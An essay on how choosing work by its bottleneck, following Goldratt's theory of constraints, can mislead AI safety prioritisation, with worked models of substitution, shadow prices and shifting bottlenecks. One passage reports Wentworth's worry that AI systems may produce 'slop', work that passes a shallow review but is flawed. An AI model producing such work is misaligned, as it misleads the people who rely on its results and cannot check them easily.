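# How choosing work by unblocking bottlenecks can mislead AI safety prioritisation

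## What it means to choose work by its bottleneck

AI safety is the research, policy work and institution-building that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People who work on it have limited staff, money and time, and they often decide how to use these by looking for the bottleneck, which is whatever currently most limits progress towards the goal. They then put the next unit of effort into relieving it.

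Several recent pieces on AI safety apply this rule. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog (2026), reported that dozens of philanthropists hoped to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years. He wrote that most of this capital was "bottlenecked on a tiny number of grant and investment advisors", and asked readers to apply for the job. MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. It described their organisations as "capacity constrained by a lack of senior researchers" and recommended six ways to improve the supply of people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that good safety practices already exist but that policymakers, mostly unaware of the problem,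 do not enforce them. It concludes from this that "an additional unit of effort does more good through advocacy and engagement" than through research.

Academic papers use this vocabulary too. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the idea that AI models' capability is what limits alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

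### Goldratt's factory

The rule comes from factory management. Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner (2007), in *The evolution of a management philosophy*, trace it to the late 1970s, when the physicist Eliyahu Goldratt helped a neighbour with scheduling at a plant that made chicken coops. Goldratt wrote a program that soon tripled the plant's output, and a commercial version followed. Its schedules left some workstations idle for part of the day, but most American plants judged workers by their individual efficiency, so workers sometimes ignored the schedule and made parts that nobody needed yet in order to look busy.

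Goldratt responded with a novel, *The Goal* (1984), written with Jeff Cox. In it, a plant manager named Alex Rogo saves his factory with the help of pointed questions from a mentor, Jonah. Goldratt meant the book largely as teaching material for plants that had bought the software, and it became a business bestseller. The method that grew out of it, the theory of constraints, is to find the one constraint that limits throughput and relieve it.

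Throughput is the rate at which a system produces what its goal calls for. Goldratt defined it for businesses as the rate at which the system generates money through sales, according to a McGraw Hill glossary, so parts in a warehouse do not count. A research organisation needs its own equivalent, perhaps the rate at which it produces findings that an AI developer or a regulator acts on. Drafts and half-finished experiments would not count.

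Goldratt defined a constraint as "anything that limits the performance of a system relative to its goal". Blackstone (2001), in *Theory of constraints*, points out that Goldratt meant something that is already limiting the system, whereas in ordinary usage a constraint is often something that might limit it. Here, a constraint is anything that limits how much of its goal a system achieves, including limits that would take effect only after others were removed. A binding constraint, or bottleneck, is a constraint whose relief would raise output now.

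Blackstone illustrates the difference with a production line of six workstations in a row, which can process 15, 12, 18, 10, 14 and 15 widgets an hour. At first customers buy only 8 an hour, so the market is the binding constraint and a faster machine anywhere on the line would be wasted. The firm then adds a salesperson, and demand rises to 12. Now station four, at 10 an hour, limits the whole line. Station one could make 15 but has to stop at 10, so it stands idle a third of the time.

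That idle third is slack, the capacity a step leaves unused because another step limits output. Blackstone argues that some slack is necessary, though managers tend to see it as waste. If station two breaks down for an hour, the first three stations need spare capacity to rebuild the stock in front of station four before the next breakdown. Running station one at full capacity all the time would only pile up unfinished widgets.

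Jonah's definition of a bottleneck in the novel is looser than the one above. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' *The Goal*, he applies the word to any resource whose capacity is equal to or less than the demand on it. Station two, with a capacity of 12 and a demand of 12, would qualify, but adding a second machine there would not increase output while station four stays at 10. The stricter definition is therefore the useful one for choosing what to work on.

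Watson and colleagues sort constraints into physical constraints, where a resource cannot meet demand, market constraints, where demand falls short of capacity, and policy constraints, which are formal or informal rules. All three occur in research. A shortage of supervisors is a physical constraint, while a shortage of officials who want to read the findings is a market constraint. MATS Research found policy constraints in large organisations that had room to grow but couldn't hire because of internal headcount rules.

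### The five focusing steps

Goldratt turned the idea into a five-step procedure. According to *The Process Of Change*, a page of A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, the steps were only implicit in the earliest versions of *The Goal*, and Goldratt set them out explicitly in later editions and in other work from 1990. *Theory of Constraints* (Şimşit, Günay and Vayvay, 2014) credits Ronen and Spector with adding two preparatory steps in 1992: defining the system and its purpose, then choosing measures that fit the purpose.

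A hypothetical research organisation aims to publish studies that AI developers act on. Each year, its junior researchers can carry out twelve studies, its two senior researchers can supervise six between them, and its editor can prepare nine for publication, so it publishes six. Such a limit on supervision is plausible, since interviewees told MATS Research that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers.

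1. Identify the constraint. Drafts wait for weeks on the senior researchers' desks while the editor has free afternoons. Senior time is the binding constraint.
2. Exploit it, which means getting the most out of the constraint with the resources already at hand. The director takes job interviews and budget forms away from the two seniors, who can now supervise eight studies a year.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision. The juniors start eight studies a year, although they could manage twelve. They use some of the time left over to check one another's drafts, so that no senior hour goes on an avoidable mistake.
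4. Elevate the constraint by adding capacity. The organisation hires a third senior researcher, and supervision rises to twelve studies a year.
5. Repeat. The editor, at nine, is now the bottleneck, and the search begins again. Goldratt added a warning against inertia, and the example shows why: if the director forgets to lift the cap of eight new studies, an old rule becomes the thing that holds the organisation back.

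The order matters because elevation usually costs money and the two steps before it often do not. People discussing bottlenecks in AI safety can overlook those two steps. Muehlhauser's post mainly calls for more grantmakers, which is the fourth step. One commenter in effect raised the second step by asking why Coefficient Giving should hire instead of investigating each grant less thoroughly. Another replied that, as far as they could tell, funders had already been doing that over the past year. The post also mentions that Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals to free staff to find founders for new projects, which is exploitation in Goldratt's sense.

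### Where the system ends

Before any of the five steps can begin, someone has to choose the system whose output they want to raise, such as a team, an organisation or a whole field. This choice is called the system boundary.

*Constraints on effective altruism*, an entry on the EA Forum, compares two organisations with ten staff each. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has close ties to AI safety.) The first has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The second has under $1 million a year and has turned away good applicants because it cannot pay them. The entry calls the first more "talent constrained" and the second more "funding constrained", and adds that most organisations lie somewhere between the two. The bottleneck is easy to identify for each organisation separately, but harder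 for the pair, which has money in one place and willing people in another. The pair may lack a way of bringing the money and people together, or the applicants who suit one organisation may not suit the other.

The claims about grantmakers, senior researchers and political will are at least partly about different systems. Muehlhauser is writing about how philanthropic money reaches projects, MATS Research about organisations that want to hire, and the essay on political will about how known safety practices come to be enforced. All three claims could be right at once. A resource that is plentiful in one system can also be scarce in another. If senior researchers limit hiring, many newly trained juniors will have time that nobody can use, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026 alone.

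The diagnoses may compete if we treat them as claims about the whole field. Whether they do depends on how closely the field resembles a single chain. A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints notes that a factory with several product lines has several weakest links at once, one for each chain, though some chains may share one.

### Why the rule appeals

The rule's most obvious attraction is that it sends effort where it can count. One of the maxims that accompanied Goldratt's software reads, "An hour saved at a non-bottleneck is just a mirage." In the invented organisation, even a brilliant second editor would not add one publication as long as supervision was limited to six studies a year. Conversely, relieving the bottleneck can have a large effect. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, because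 he says the money is already available and hiring one fewer person usually leaves it unspent for another year.

The rule also gives many people a common target. Blackstone describes the constraint as a "focusing point" around which managers can organise a business, and a field without managers may need one even more. No one directs AI safety as a whole, so students, donors and founders make their own decisions, often without talking to one another. An agreed bottleneck still lets them work towards the same goal. One such decision, described in the EA Forum entry, is whether to work on a cause directly or earn money elsewhere to fund it. The answer depends heavily on whether the cause is short of people or short of money, although the entry warns that people have at times misused this distinction.

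The bottleneck rule also saves work. A full comparison of options would require estimates of what one more researcher, one more advocate, one more grantmaker and one more million dollars would each achieve, and each estimate is hard to make. The rule replaces them all with a single finding, the location of the bottleneck. On a factory floor that can be easy to find, since the people responsible for getting orders out on time usually have a fair idea where the work gets stuck.

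Choosing work by its bottleneck has worked in factories. Blackstone cites Kent Moore Cabinets, a Texas firm that adopted Goldratt's scheduling method in 1989 and within a year went from $6 million to $10 million in sales with the same 120 employees. Watson and colleagues list studies in which plants run on Goldratt's principles outperformed plants run on rival systems. However, Blackstone contributed to both reviews, and a single firm's sales growth can have other causes. Dan Trietsch, a critic who denies that the five steps amount to a theory or that anyone is obliged to follow them, still grants that they are a useful way to focus and have an "impressive track record". That record comes largely from settings where output is easy to count.

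### Four assumptions

Choosing work by its bottleneck is sound advice only if four things are true, and each of them can turn out false.

1. The constraint stays put long enough. Training a senior researcher takes years, and the effort pays off in full only if senior researchers are still what the field lacks at the end of them. In Blackstone's factory a single extra salesperson was enough to move the constraint from the market to station four, a kind of shift that Goldratt's fifth step at least anticipates.
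2. The constraint limits the whole system. In a scene from *The Goal* that James Martin summarises in a study guide, Alex boasts that new robots have raised productivity by 36 per cent. Under questioning he admits that the plant has not shipped even one more product a day as a result. The robots had improved some departments and left the factory's output where it was.
3. Someone has correctly identified the constraint among all the others. Goldratt said that he very rarely found a true bottleneck on the shop floor and usually found a production policy behind the apparent one. Similar doubts greeted Muehlhauser's post. One commenter named five organisations that he thought could already put another $10 million to good use, which would be strange if a lack of people to find and vet projects were the obstacle. Muehlhauser replied that even a group he rates highly can go short for several reasons,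 one of them being that it is waiting for a grantmaker with time to look at it.
4. The goal is worth reaching. Goldratt's method starts from a stated purpose and contains no test of it. For a business, Blackstone takes the purpose to be making money now and in the future, and goes straight on to the constraint. A research organisation could follow all five steps faultlessly and double its output of studies that nobody needed, or of techniques that make dangerous systems easier to build.

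## When the tightest constraint is the best place to work

Even when an organisation has a worthwhile goal and knows exactly where its bottleneck is, whether the next dollar is best spent there depends on how the organisation's inputs combine to produce output and how much it costs to relieve the bottleneck. In the simplest model, extra effort only helps at the bottleneck. In more flexible models, the bottleneck is often a good place to work but sometimes the wrong one.

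### Output as a minimum

A hypothetical research organisation has enough money for 12 projects a year, enough researchers for 20, enough mentors for 5 and enough reviewers for 6. Every project needs all four, and no amount of one makes up for a lack of another. The number of projects it completes is therefore the smallest of the four numbers:

output = min(12, 20, 5, 6) = 5

Enough mentoring for one more project raises output to 6. Doubling the budget leaves it at 5, because the organisation already has money for seven projects that nobody can mentor. More researchers or reviewers would achieve equally little. (A second helping of mentoring would also add nothing on its own, since the reviewers stop at 6.)

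In this model the bottleneck rule is exact. A little more of any input other than the bottleneck adds nothing, so Goldratt's maxim that an hour saved at a non-bottleneck is a mirage is literally true.

Some production is limited by its scarcest input. In an exchange on the EA Forum, Rory Fenton describes a car factory that makes 100 wheels, 20 front axles and 40 windshields a day. It can finish only 20 cars, and increasing wheel production to 400 would not add another. A commenter objected that in practice, increasing any input often raises output, even if the most limiting one matters much more. Fenton replied that this depends on how closely the system resembles a strict sequence of steps.

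Inputs are easier to substitute in research than in car-making. An organisation that is short of mentors can pay for outside courses, or pick projects that need less supervision. One that is short of reviewers can ask its researchers to check each other's drafts. These substitutes are usually worse, but they still help, so extra money has some value even when mentors are the scarcest input.

### When one input can stand in for another

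Economists describe how easily one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written here as s. At zero, one input cannot replace the other at all. As s grows, the two become closer to interchangeable. A standard formula for output from two equally important inputs, x₁ and x₂, keeps s constant:

output = (½·x₁^r + ½·x₂^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

As s falls towards 0, the result approaches the smaller of the two inputs, as in the minimum model. As s approaches 1, the result approaches √(x₁x₂).

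Differentiating the formula gives the value of a little more of each input. For x₁ this is proportional to x₁^(r−1), for x₂ it is proportional to x₂^(r−1), and the factor in front is the same for both. Dividing one by the other leaves a simple expression:

value of a little more x₁ ÷ value of a little more x₂ = (x₂/x₁)^(1/s)

Suppose x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 9, each measured by the number of projects it could support. (Without a common unit, calling one scarcer would mean little.) At s = 1, a small increase in the scarce input is worth 9/4, or 2.25, times as much as an equal increase in the abundant one. At s = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the multiple rises to about 5.1.

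The table covers five elasticities. The middle columns give the effect of adding one whole unit of either input, and the last column gives the multiple from the formula.

| Elasticity s | Output with 4 and 9 | Gain from one more scarce unit | Gain from one more abundant unit | Value of scarce input as a multiple of abundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 5.54 | 0.89 | 0.18 | about 5.1 |
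| 1 | 6.00 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| no limit (interchangeable) | 6.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The scarce input is worth more in every row except the last, but it often costs more too. The last column also gives the break-even price. At s = 1, the abundant input is the better buy once the scarce one costs more than 2.25 times as much.

Suppose the scarce input costs three times as much as the abundant one, and the organisation can afford either one more scarce unit or three more abundant ones. At s = 1, the scarce unit raises output to 6.71 and the three abundant units raise it to 6.93, so the organisation should buy the abundant input. At s = 0.5, the scarce unit raises output to 6.43 and the abundant units raise it to 6.00, so the bottleneck rule is right again.

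The quantities and prices are the same in these two cases. A director who knows that mentors are scarce and what they cost still has to judge how badly the organisation would do with more money and the same mentors. The answer may also change with time. Next month's projects need the mentors they were designed around, but over a few years the organisation could design projects that need fewer mentors.

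### Shadow prices and the cost of relief

Both models are ways to calculate a shadow price, which is the gain in the objective from one more unit of a limited resource, with everything else fixed. The resource to expand first is the one with the highest ratio of shadow price to the cost of obtaining another unit.

Mabin (1995), in *Using spreadsheet optimisation facilities as a decision aid*, works through an example that Goldratt used. A plant makes two products, P and Q. Each unit of P brings in $45 after material costs, and each unit of Q brings in $60. Customers will buy up to 100 P and 50 Q a week. Both products pass through four processes, and the tightest is process B, which has 2,400 minutes available a week. A unit of P takes 15 minutes on B, and a unit of Q takes 30.

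A manager who favours the product with the higher margin makes 50 Q and uses the rest of B's time for 60 P. After $6,000 in weekly operating expenses, the plant loses $300. Goldratt's rule ranks the products by what they earn per minute at the bottleneck. P earns $3 a minute and Q earns $2, so the plant should make all 100 P first and then 30 Q. It then makes a profit of $300 with the same equipment.

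Mabin then calculates the shadow prices with linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan when several limits apply at once. An extra minute on B is worth $2, because the plant would use it to make a thirtieth of a Q. An extra minute on any of the other three processes is worth nothing, because they have spare time. These prices hold only over a certain range, because with 600 more minutes on B the plant would be making all the Q that customers want.

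The calculation also shows that the number of customers for P is a binding constraint. One more order for P brings in $45 but takes 15 minutes on B that could otherwise produce half a Q, worth $30, so the order adds $15. If an hour of overtime on B costs $100 and a $100 advertisement brings in ten orders for P, the overtime earns $120 and the advertisement earns $150. The advertisement is therefore the better purchase, even though process B is the obvious bottleneck on the factory floor.

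Dividing by cost also matters in the minimum model, where it affects which organisation to fund. In the organisation with five mentored projects, money, researchers and reviewers all have a shadow price of zero, so mentoring is the best thing to fund at any price if the donor is committed to helping this organisation. But if an extra mentored project costs $500,000 here and an equally good one costs $200,000 at another organisation, a donor with a wider system boundary should fund the other organisation instead.

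### When two constraints bind

Ranking options by their return at the bottleneck worked for P and Q. It can go badly wrong when two resources limit the output together. Imagine an organisation that can choose between two kinds of project, with at most 12 of each available:

| Project | Worth | Mentor-weeks | Review-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 |

There are 40 mentor-weeks and 36 review-weeks available. Doing everything would take 60 mentor-weeks and 48 review-weeks. Mentor time is therefore 20 weeks short and review time 12 weeks short, so mentors look like the bottleneck.

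Each A project is worth 3 per mentor-week and each B project about 1.7, so a director who follows the rule does all 12 A projects before any B. These use all 36 review-weeks, leaving none for B projects, and 16 of the supposedly scarce mentor-weeks go unused. The total worth is 72.

The best plan in whole projects is 10 A and 6 B. It uses 38 mentor-weeks and all 36 review-weeks, and is worth 90. Giving up two A projects frees enough review time for six B projects, which use the idle mentors.

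The director's mistake was ranking projects by one resource when two matter, so switching to the other bottleneck doesn't help. Treating reviewers as the constraint reverses the ranking, since B yields 5 per review-week and A yields 2. The organisation then does 12 B projects, has enough mentoring left for two A projects, and again ends up with 72.

Mentor-weeks and review-weeks have similar shadow prices. If the organisation could do fractions of a project, an extra mentor-week would add about 1.29 and an extra review-week about 1.14. Review-weeks are therefore the better buy once a mentor-week costs more than about 1.13 times as much as a review-week. Telling donors that the organisation is "mentor-constrained" would be poor advice.

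### The dispute over Goldratt's product-mix rule

Researchers in production management argued about this problem for years, because Goldratt's method seemed to offer managers a simple substitute for linear programming. In 1992 Luebbe and Finch compared the two on one of Goldratt's examples and concluded that his method did just as well. But in *Optimizing theory of constraints when new product alternatives exist*, Lee and Plenert (1993) studied a version of the P and Q problem in which the plant could also introduce new products, and found that linear programming came closer to Goldratt's own aim of maximising throughput.

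Maday and Posnack separately defended the rule in 1994. They thought, as Mabin does, that Lee and Plenert had applied the method ungenerously and that a plant using it as Goldratt intended would reach the same answer as linear programming. But Mabin concedes that the published procedure for choosing products is open to interpretation and so cannot guarantee the best plan.

*The TOC-based algorithm for solving product mix problems* (Hsu and Chung, 1998) illustrates the difficulty with an example adapted from one of Plenert's. A plant makes four products on seven resources, each available for 2,400 minutes. Meeting all demand would overload resource B the most, by 1,050 minutes. Ranking the products by earnings per minute of B produces a plan that fits B exactly, but the plant could not carry it out because the plan needs 500 more minutes than resource A has and 550 more than resource D has.

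Hsu and Chung fix the rule by applying it repeatedly. After dealing with the most overloaded resource, the planner finds the next one, cuts output of the product that earns least per minute there, and adjusts the earlier choices to keep the previous bottleneck exactly full. The planner repeats this until no resource is overloaded. Each step gives the same result as a standard linear programming method. Maday and Posnack were therefore right that a careful user of Goldratt's ideas can find the best plan, but that user has to track every binding constraint, which removes most of the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

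The unrepaired rule can earn far less than the best plan. Warren's *Production Mix Problems* gives a case with two products and two workstations in which the best plan earns 65 and the rule earns 50, whichever workstation the planner calls the bottleneck. Warren then constructs a family of cases in which the loss has no limit. Each product relies heavily on its own machine and lightly on all the others. The rule makes 100 of one product, which fills that product's machine, so no other product can be made. The planner could instead make 50 of every product. With ten products, that would earn 500 compared with the rule's 100, and the gap keeps growing as products are added.

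Warren invented these cases to make the rule look bad, but also proved that the rule can fail only if at least two bottlenecks bind in the best plan. Warren hoped this was rare in practice, but knew of one industrial plant where it had happened and thought there might be many more.

Watson and colleagues report a common complaint that Goldratt's approach gives plans that are feasible but not always the best. Many of its proponents reply that mathematically optimal schedules rest on assumptions that fail when machines break down and jobs run late. Mabin points out that linear programming treats every number as known and constant, which is never true of a factory, so she recommends using it within Goldratt's five steps, not in place of them.

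Variability does not make the usual way of identifying bottlenecks reliable, however. *Complexity and workload considerations in product mix decisions* tested several planning methods in simulation and found that the usual way of identifying the bottleneck is neither effective nor accurate for complex operations in real job shops (workshops that handle many different kinds of order).

Research is harder to plan than any of these factories. Nobody can say in advance that a project will need exactly three review-weeks, and a linear program full of guesses would look more precise than it is. Given the arithmetic, it still seems worth doing a quick check of how close the second constraint is to binding before ranking everything by the first. In the mentor and reviewer example, trying a few mixes by hand would have been enough to beat the rule.

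### Wentworth's road trip

Everything so far has been about quantities of mentors, minutes and money. In *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a different reason to work on the bottleneck. He argues that work on other parts of the problem has to fit the bottleneck's eventual solution, and that most of it won't.

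Wentworth makes the case with a parable. Before online maps, seven friends are planning a drive from San Francisco to a hotel in Los Angeles. Alice works on the central problem of choosing the main route, while the others try to make themselves useful.

One of them plans a route between Monterey and San Luis Obispo, two towns near the coast. Another starts from the car park in San Francisco and looks for roads that head south. A third works backwards from the hotel, and a fourth finds a petrol station halfway along the coast. Then Alice works out that they should take Interstate 5, which runs inland, so all four pieces of work are useless.

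Two friends do better. One buys snacks, which are welcome on any route. The other looks at the map and notices that only a couple of easy passes lead through the mountains north of Los Angeles, so she works out how to reach the hotel from each. When Alice settles on Interstate 5, the last part of the route is already planned.

Alice never had to worry about whether her answer suited the others. Choosing the main route was the hard part, so if her choice ruined the plan for petrol, the friends could easily find another petrol station. Wentworth concludes that people who work away from the bottleneck must produce results that work with a wide range of possible solutions to the central problem, because they don't yet know which one will succeed. People working on the bottleneck are largely free of this requirement. If those working elsewhere ignore it, their contribution will most likely be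 "completely worthless", rather than small but useful as they had hoped.

Wentworth leaves a blank in the post for the reader's own research field, and admits in a footnote that he has AI alignment and safety in mind.

Wentworth uses "bottleneck" for the hardest or most costly part of a problem, which need not be a binding constraint. People who know the main route to Los Angeles still need petrol to get there. The route example also differs from Fenton's factory, where the scarcest input limits output. Extra wheels in the factory are useless today but will fit the next cars as soon as more axles arrive, whereas the petrol station on the coast will never be useful to people driving inland. The station's value is roughly what it would be worth on a suitable route, multiplied by the chance that Alice chooses such a route.

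This gives the bottleneck rule a stronger justification than idle capacity does, because work in the wrong place cannot wait until the bottleneck moves. It also identifies useful work away from the bottleneck. One commenter on the post proposed better tools for observation and measurement, since these help whatever the eventual answer is. The commenter gave the example of the magnifying glass, whose improvement turned out to matter enormously to medicine, and suggested that its counterpart in AI was interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

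### Fields that advance in many small parts

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that many fields don't look like the road trip. Most of the work in them, he said, is making small components slightly better, and the components fit together easily. His main example was making AI systems more capable with current methods, where many parts are mostly independent and their improvements multiply. He also listed medicine, mechanical engineering, education, computer chess and SAT solving (the automated solving of certain logic problems).

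If output is the product of several components, improving any one of them by 10 per cent raises output by 10 per cent. Five teams that each improve a different component by 10 per cent together raise output by about 61 per cent, without having to agree on which component matters most. This is essentially the case of s = 1 in the substitution formula. An extra unit of a scarce component is still worth more than an extra unit of an abundant one, but only because it is a larger percentage increase. The best place to work is wherever a given percentage improvement takes the least effort, which may not be the weakest component.

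Wentworth answered that such fields also had central problems but have already solved them. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, now advances through many small improvements because its big questions are settled. When a field still has a problem that its current approach cannot solve, progress on smaller questions within that approach is unlikely to carry over to whatever replaces it. Wentworth thought it "extremely obvious and very overdetermined" that AI safety would change its approach in this way before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

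Greenblatt did not find this obvious. He thought people might hand over all technical and strategic work to AI systems before any new approach became necessary, and that they could judge whether those systems were trustworthy without first knowing how to align a superintelligence. He thought careful use of current methods, with a lot of experimentation, could reduce the risk from eventually handing off to superintelligence to perhaps 25 per cent, and he could imagine someone persuading him of a considerably lower figure.

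Wentworth objected that AI systems may produce "slop", work that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't. To hand research over to these systems safely, people would need to tell good research from slop and know that the systems' more powerful successors would remain aligned. In Wentworth's view, these two problems are the core of aligning superintelligence, so people would have to solve them before they could hand over safely.

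Greenblatt conceded that the most extreme imaginable computers would very likely not run on machine learning. Wentworth conceded that someone could deliberately push today's methods all the way to superintelligence, though he thought this was very unlikely to happen and was unsure whether it would work even in principle.

They therefore disagree about where to work because they disagree about how AI will develop. If current methods last until AI systems can take over the research, small improvements to current safety techniques may multiply, as Greenblatt expects. If a new approach arrives first, many of those improvements will be like the petrol station on the coast. The parable cannot settle this, because it assumes a trip with one decisive choice. The LessWrong moderator who selected the post for wider attention praised its clarity but pointed out that it gives little argument for assuming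 that a field has one central bottleneck far more important than anything else.

Greenblatt's examples can also be disputed. A mechanical engineer who now works in AI governance wrote that mechanical engineering fits Greenblatt's description only in standardised areas. When developing something new, such as a surgical robot, the hard part is usually working out the requirements: which tools it must hold, how far it must move and how much room it has. If those are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. The engineer added that robotics as a whole looks more like an accumulation of many small advances, but that one or a few large bottlenecks tend to hold it back at any given time. Whether a field resembles the road trip may depend on where someone draws the system boundary and how long a period they consider.

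### Betting on a likely route

Ruby, another commenter, accepted the road trip as a model but argued that the friends don't need a contribution that suits every route. If one of them thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that Alice will choose Interstate 5, it seems reasonable to prepare for that route and switch if the evidence changes. The work might turn out to be useless, but its expected value could still be higher than that of work that helps on every route.

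A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a detailed plan for Interstate 5 is worth 10 if the friends go that way and nothing otherwise, while snacks are worth 5 on any route. With a 65 per cent chance that they take Interstate 5, the plan has an expected value of 6.5, which is more than the snacks are worth. If the chance were below 50 per cent, the plan would be worth less than the snacks. With a hundred equally likely routes, its expected value would be only 0.1.

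Wentworth agreed that the bet is fine for someone who really knows enough to give one route a 65 per cent chance. The difficult case is when nobody knows the main options and the range of possibilities is huge. Ruby and Wentworth thus both assume that a contribution has to fit the central solution, but they differ over how much anyone can know about that solution in advance.

Other readers pointed out that a field can make many such bets at once. Work with a small chance of fitting may be a disappointing use of one person's career, but a community that spreads its people over many possibilities is more likely to have the right piece when it needs it. One commenter welcomed the large quantity of obscure scientific research because some earlier study often turned out to bear on a new question. Wentworth replied that the useful studies are predictably the ones that generalise, and that people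 can recognise much worthless research beforehand. He suspected that some people defend apparently pointless work because they want to believe their own research matters. He raises a similar concern in a separate essay on what the field rewards.

The case for spreading out is strongest when people hold different views about the likely route and can change direction easily. It is weaker if everyone expects the same route, or if a contribution takes so many years that the person making it cannot switch. It also depends on someone working on the main route, because if everyone only prepares for possible routes, nobody makes progress along any of them.

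A later comment on Wentworth's post added two people to the parable. The "Time Buyer" looks for measures that may not work against the hardest version of the problem but can delay disaster while Alice is still thinking. The "Trip Canceler" tries to persuade everyone to cancel the journey, or at least postpone it.

The Time Buyer and the Trip Canceler don't need to know which route Alice will choose. The Time Buyer's work only has to last until she finds one, and if the Trip Canceler succeeds completely, nobody needs a route. In AI safety, their counterparts are temporary safeguards and efforts to slow or stop the development of dangerous systems. These can partly substitute for a solution to alignment, so even a field with one very hard central problem may have good reasons to assign people to other work. How many it should assign depends on how well the substitutes work and what resources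 they require, as in the choice between mentors and money.

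## Bottlenecks that move once they are relieved

The arithmetic about mentors and reviewers compared small changes at a single moment. Large or slow efforts are harder to judge because the bottleneck may move before they are finished.

The organisation in the minimum model could mentor 5 projects a year and review 6, and it had money for 12 and researchers for 20. Suppose a donor hears that mentors are the bottleneck and pays for five more, each of whom can take on one project a year. The donor hopes for five extra projects and gets one:

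output = min(12, 20, 10, 6) = 6

The other four mentors supervise drafts that nobody has time to review.

### How much relief to buy

Relieving a bottleneck increases output only until the next constraint binds, which here happens after one extra project. If each mentor or reviewer costs $100,000 a year, hiring five mentors alone produces one extra project for $500,000. Hiring four reviewers as well produces five extra projects for $900,000, or $180,000 each. Hiring only one mentor is still the cheapest option per project, at $100,000 for one extra project.

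When one input can partly replace another, the gains from adding more of one input shrink gradually instead of stopping abruptly. If mentoring and review are the only two inputs and their elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the first extra mentor adds about 0.55 of a project and the fifth adds about 0.30.

It is therefore risky to take an estimate of what one more person would achieve and multiply it by a large number of hires. Muehlhauser's figure of more than $30 million for a new grantmaker's first year applies to the next few hires. By the fiftieth, the good projects might already have funding. Anyone who announces a bottleneck would help readers by also estimating how much relief it needs.

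### When too many people answer the call

A donor can at least count the mentors she pays for, but people who respond to a public call usually can't see who else is responding.

Suppose a field has 20 posts it cannot fill, and suitable candidates need two years of training. A respected organisation publishes an article about the shortage, and 60 readers each decide to retrain because the posts are empty. The posts stay empty for the next two years, so the article still looks accurate and may attract more people. Then 60 trained candidates apply for the 20 posts, and 40 of them do not get one.

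Counting vacancies was the wrong way to measure the gap. Six months after the article appeared, the field had 20 vacancies and 60 people in training, a surplus of 40. A public register of trainees would have revealed this. Without one, each of the 60 could in theory have retrained with a probability of one in three, which would have produced about 20 candidates, but few people choose a career at random.

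Economists call a similar pattern in farming a cobweb cycle. When pork prices are high, many farmers raise more pigs, and prices fall once all the pigs reach the market together.

The call may still have done more good than harm. Suppose each person who retrains gives up 1 unit of value and each filled post is worth 10. The 20 filled posts are then worth 200 and the 60 trainees give up 60, for a net gain of 140. Exactly 20 trainees would have given a net gain of 180. Employers also benefit from having 60 people to choose from, which might make up some of the difference. But most of the loss falls on the 40 people who followed the advice and didn't get a post.

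The number of posts can also change during those two years. A large new donor might fund 20 more, turning a shortage of money into a shortage of people, or an existing donor might withdraw and leave only five. New software could do part of the job. Any of these changes could happen even if the original shortage was diagnosed correctly.

### Bottlenecks that wander around the factory

Goldratt knew that chance could hold up a production line even when no step was slower than the others. In *The Goal*, Alex has five boys on a scout hike pass matches along a row of bowls. Each boy rolls a die and moves that many matches to the next bowl, or all he has if he has fewer. Each roll averages 3.5, so a manager might expect about 3.5 matches to come off the end of the row each round.

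But a boy who rolls a six cannot move six matches if the boy before him has passed on only two. The bowls start empty, so the number of matches that reach the end in the first round is the lowest of the five rolls, which averages about 1.6. More get through in later rounds because matches pile up between the boys. All five boys have the same capacity, and the dice determine which of them holds up the others.

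Goldratt nonetheless built his scheduling method around a fixed bottleneck, and claimed that in his experience bottleneck movement was not a problem. Christoph Roser, a manufacturing researcher who used to work at Toyota's research laboratories, disagrees. He writes in *A Critical Look at Goldratt’s Drum-Buffer-Rope Method*, on AllAboutLean, that shifting bottlenecks are "not the exception but the norm" in most manufacturing systems. Keeping larger stocks of parts between the machines makes the bottleneck move less, but has drawbacks.

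Roser and two colleagues at Toyota developed the active period method to track a bottleneck as it moves between machines. At any moment, the bottleneck is the machine whose current unbroken stretch of activity is the longest from start to finish. A machine that keeps stopping to wait for parts is probably not the one making others wait. Repairs and tool changes count as activity because they hold up the rest of the line just as processing does. When the bottleneck's active stretch overlaps with that of the next bottleneck, the overlap counts as a shift from one to the other.

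In *Shifting Bottleneck Detection* (2002), Roser, Nakano and Tanaka tried this on a simulated line of four machines. Machine 3 was slightly slower than the others, so it was the obvious main bottleneck.

| Machine | Average seconds per part | Time as sole bottleneck | Time in a shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 12.7% | 20.4% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 32.5% | 29.3% | 61.8% |
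| 4 | 1.0 | 7.3% | 15.2% | 22.5% |

The totals add up to more than 100 per cent because each shift involves two machines. Machine 3 was the sole bottleneck only about a third of the time. Machine 1 held up the line more often than machines 2 and 4, although all three were equally fast and equally busy.

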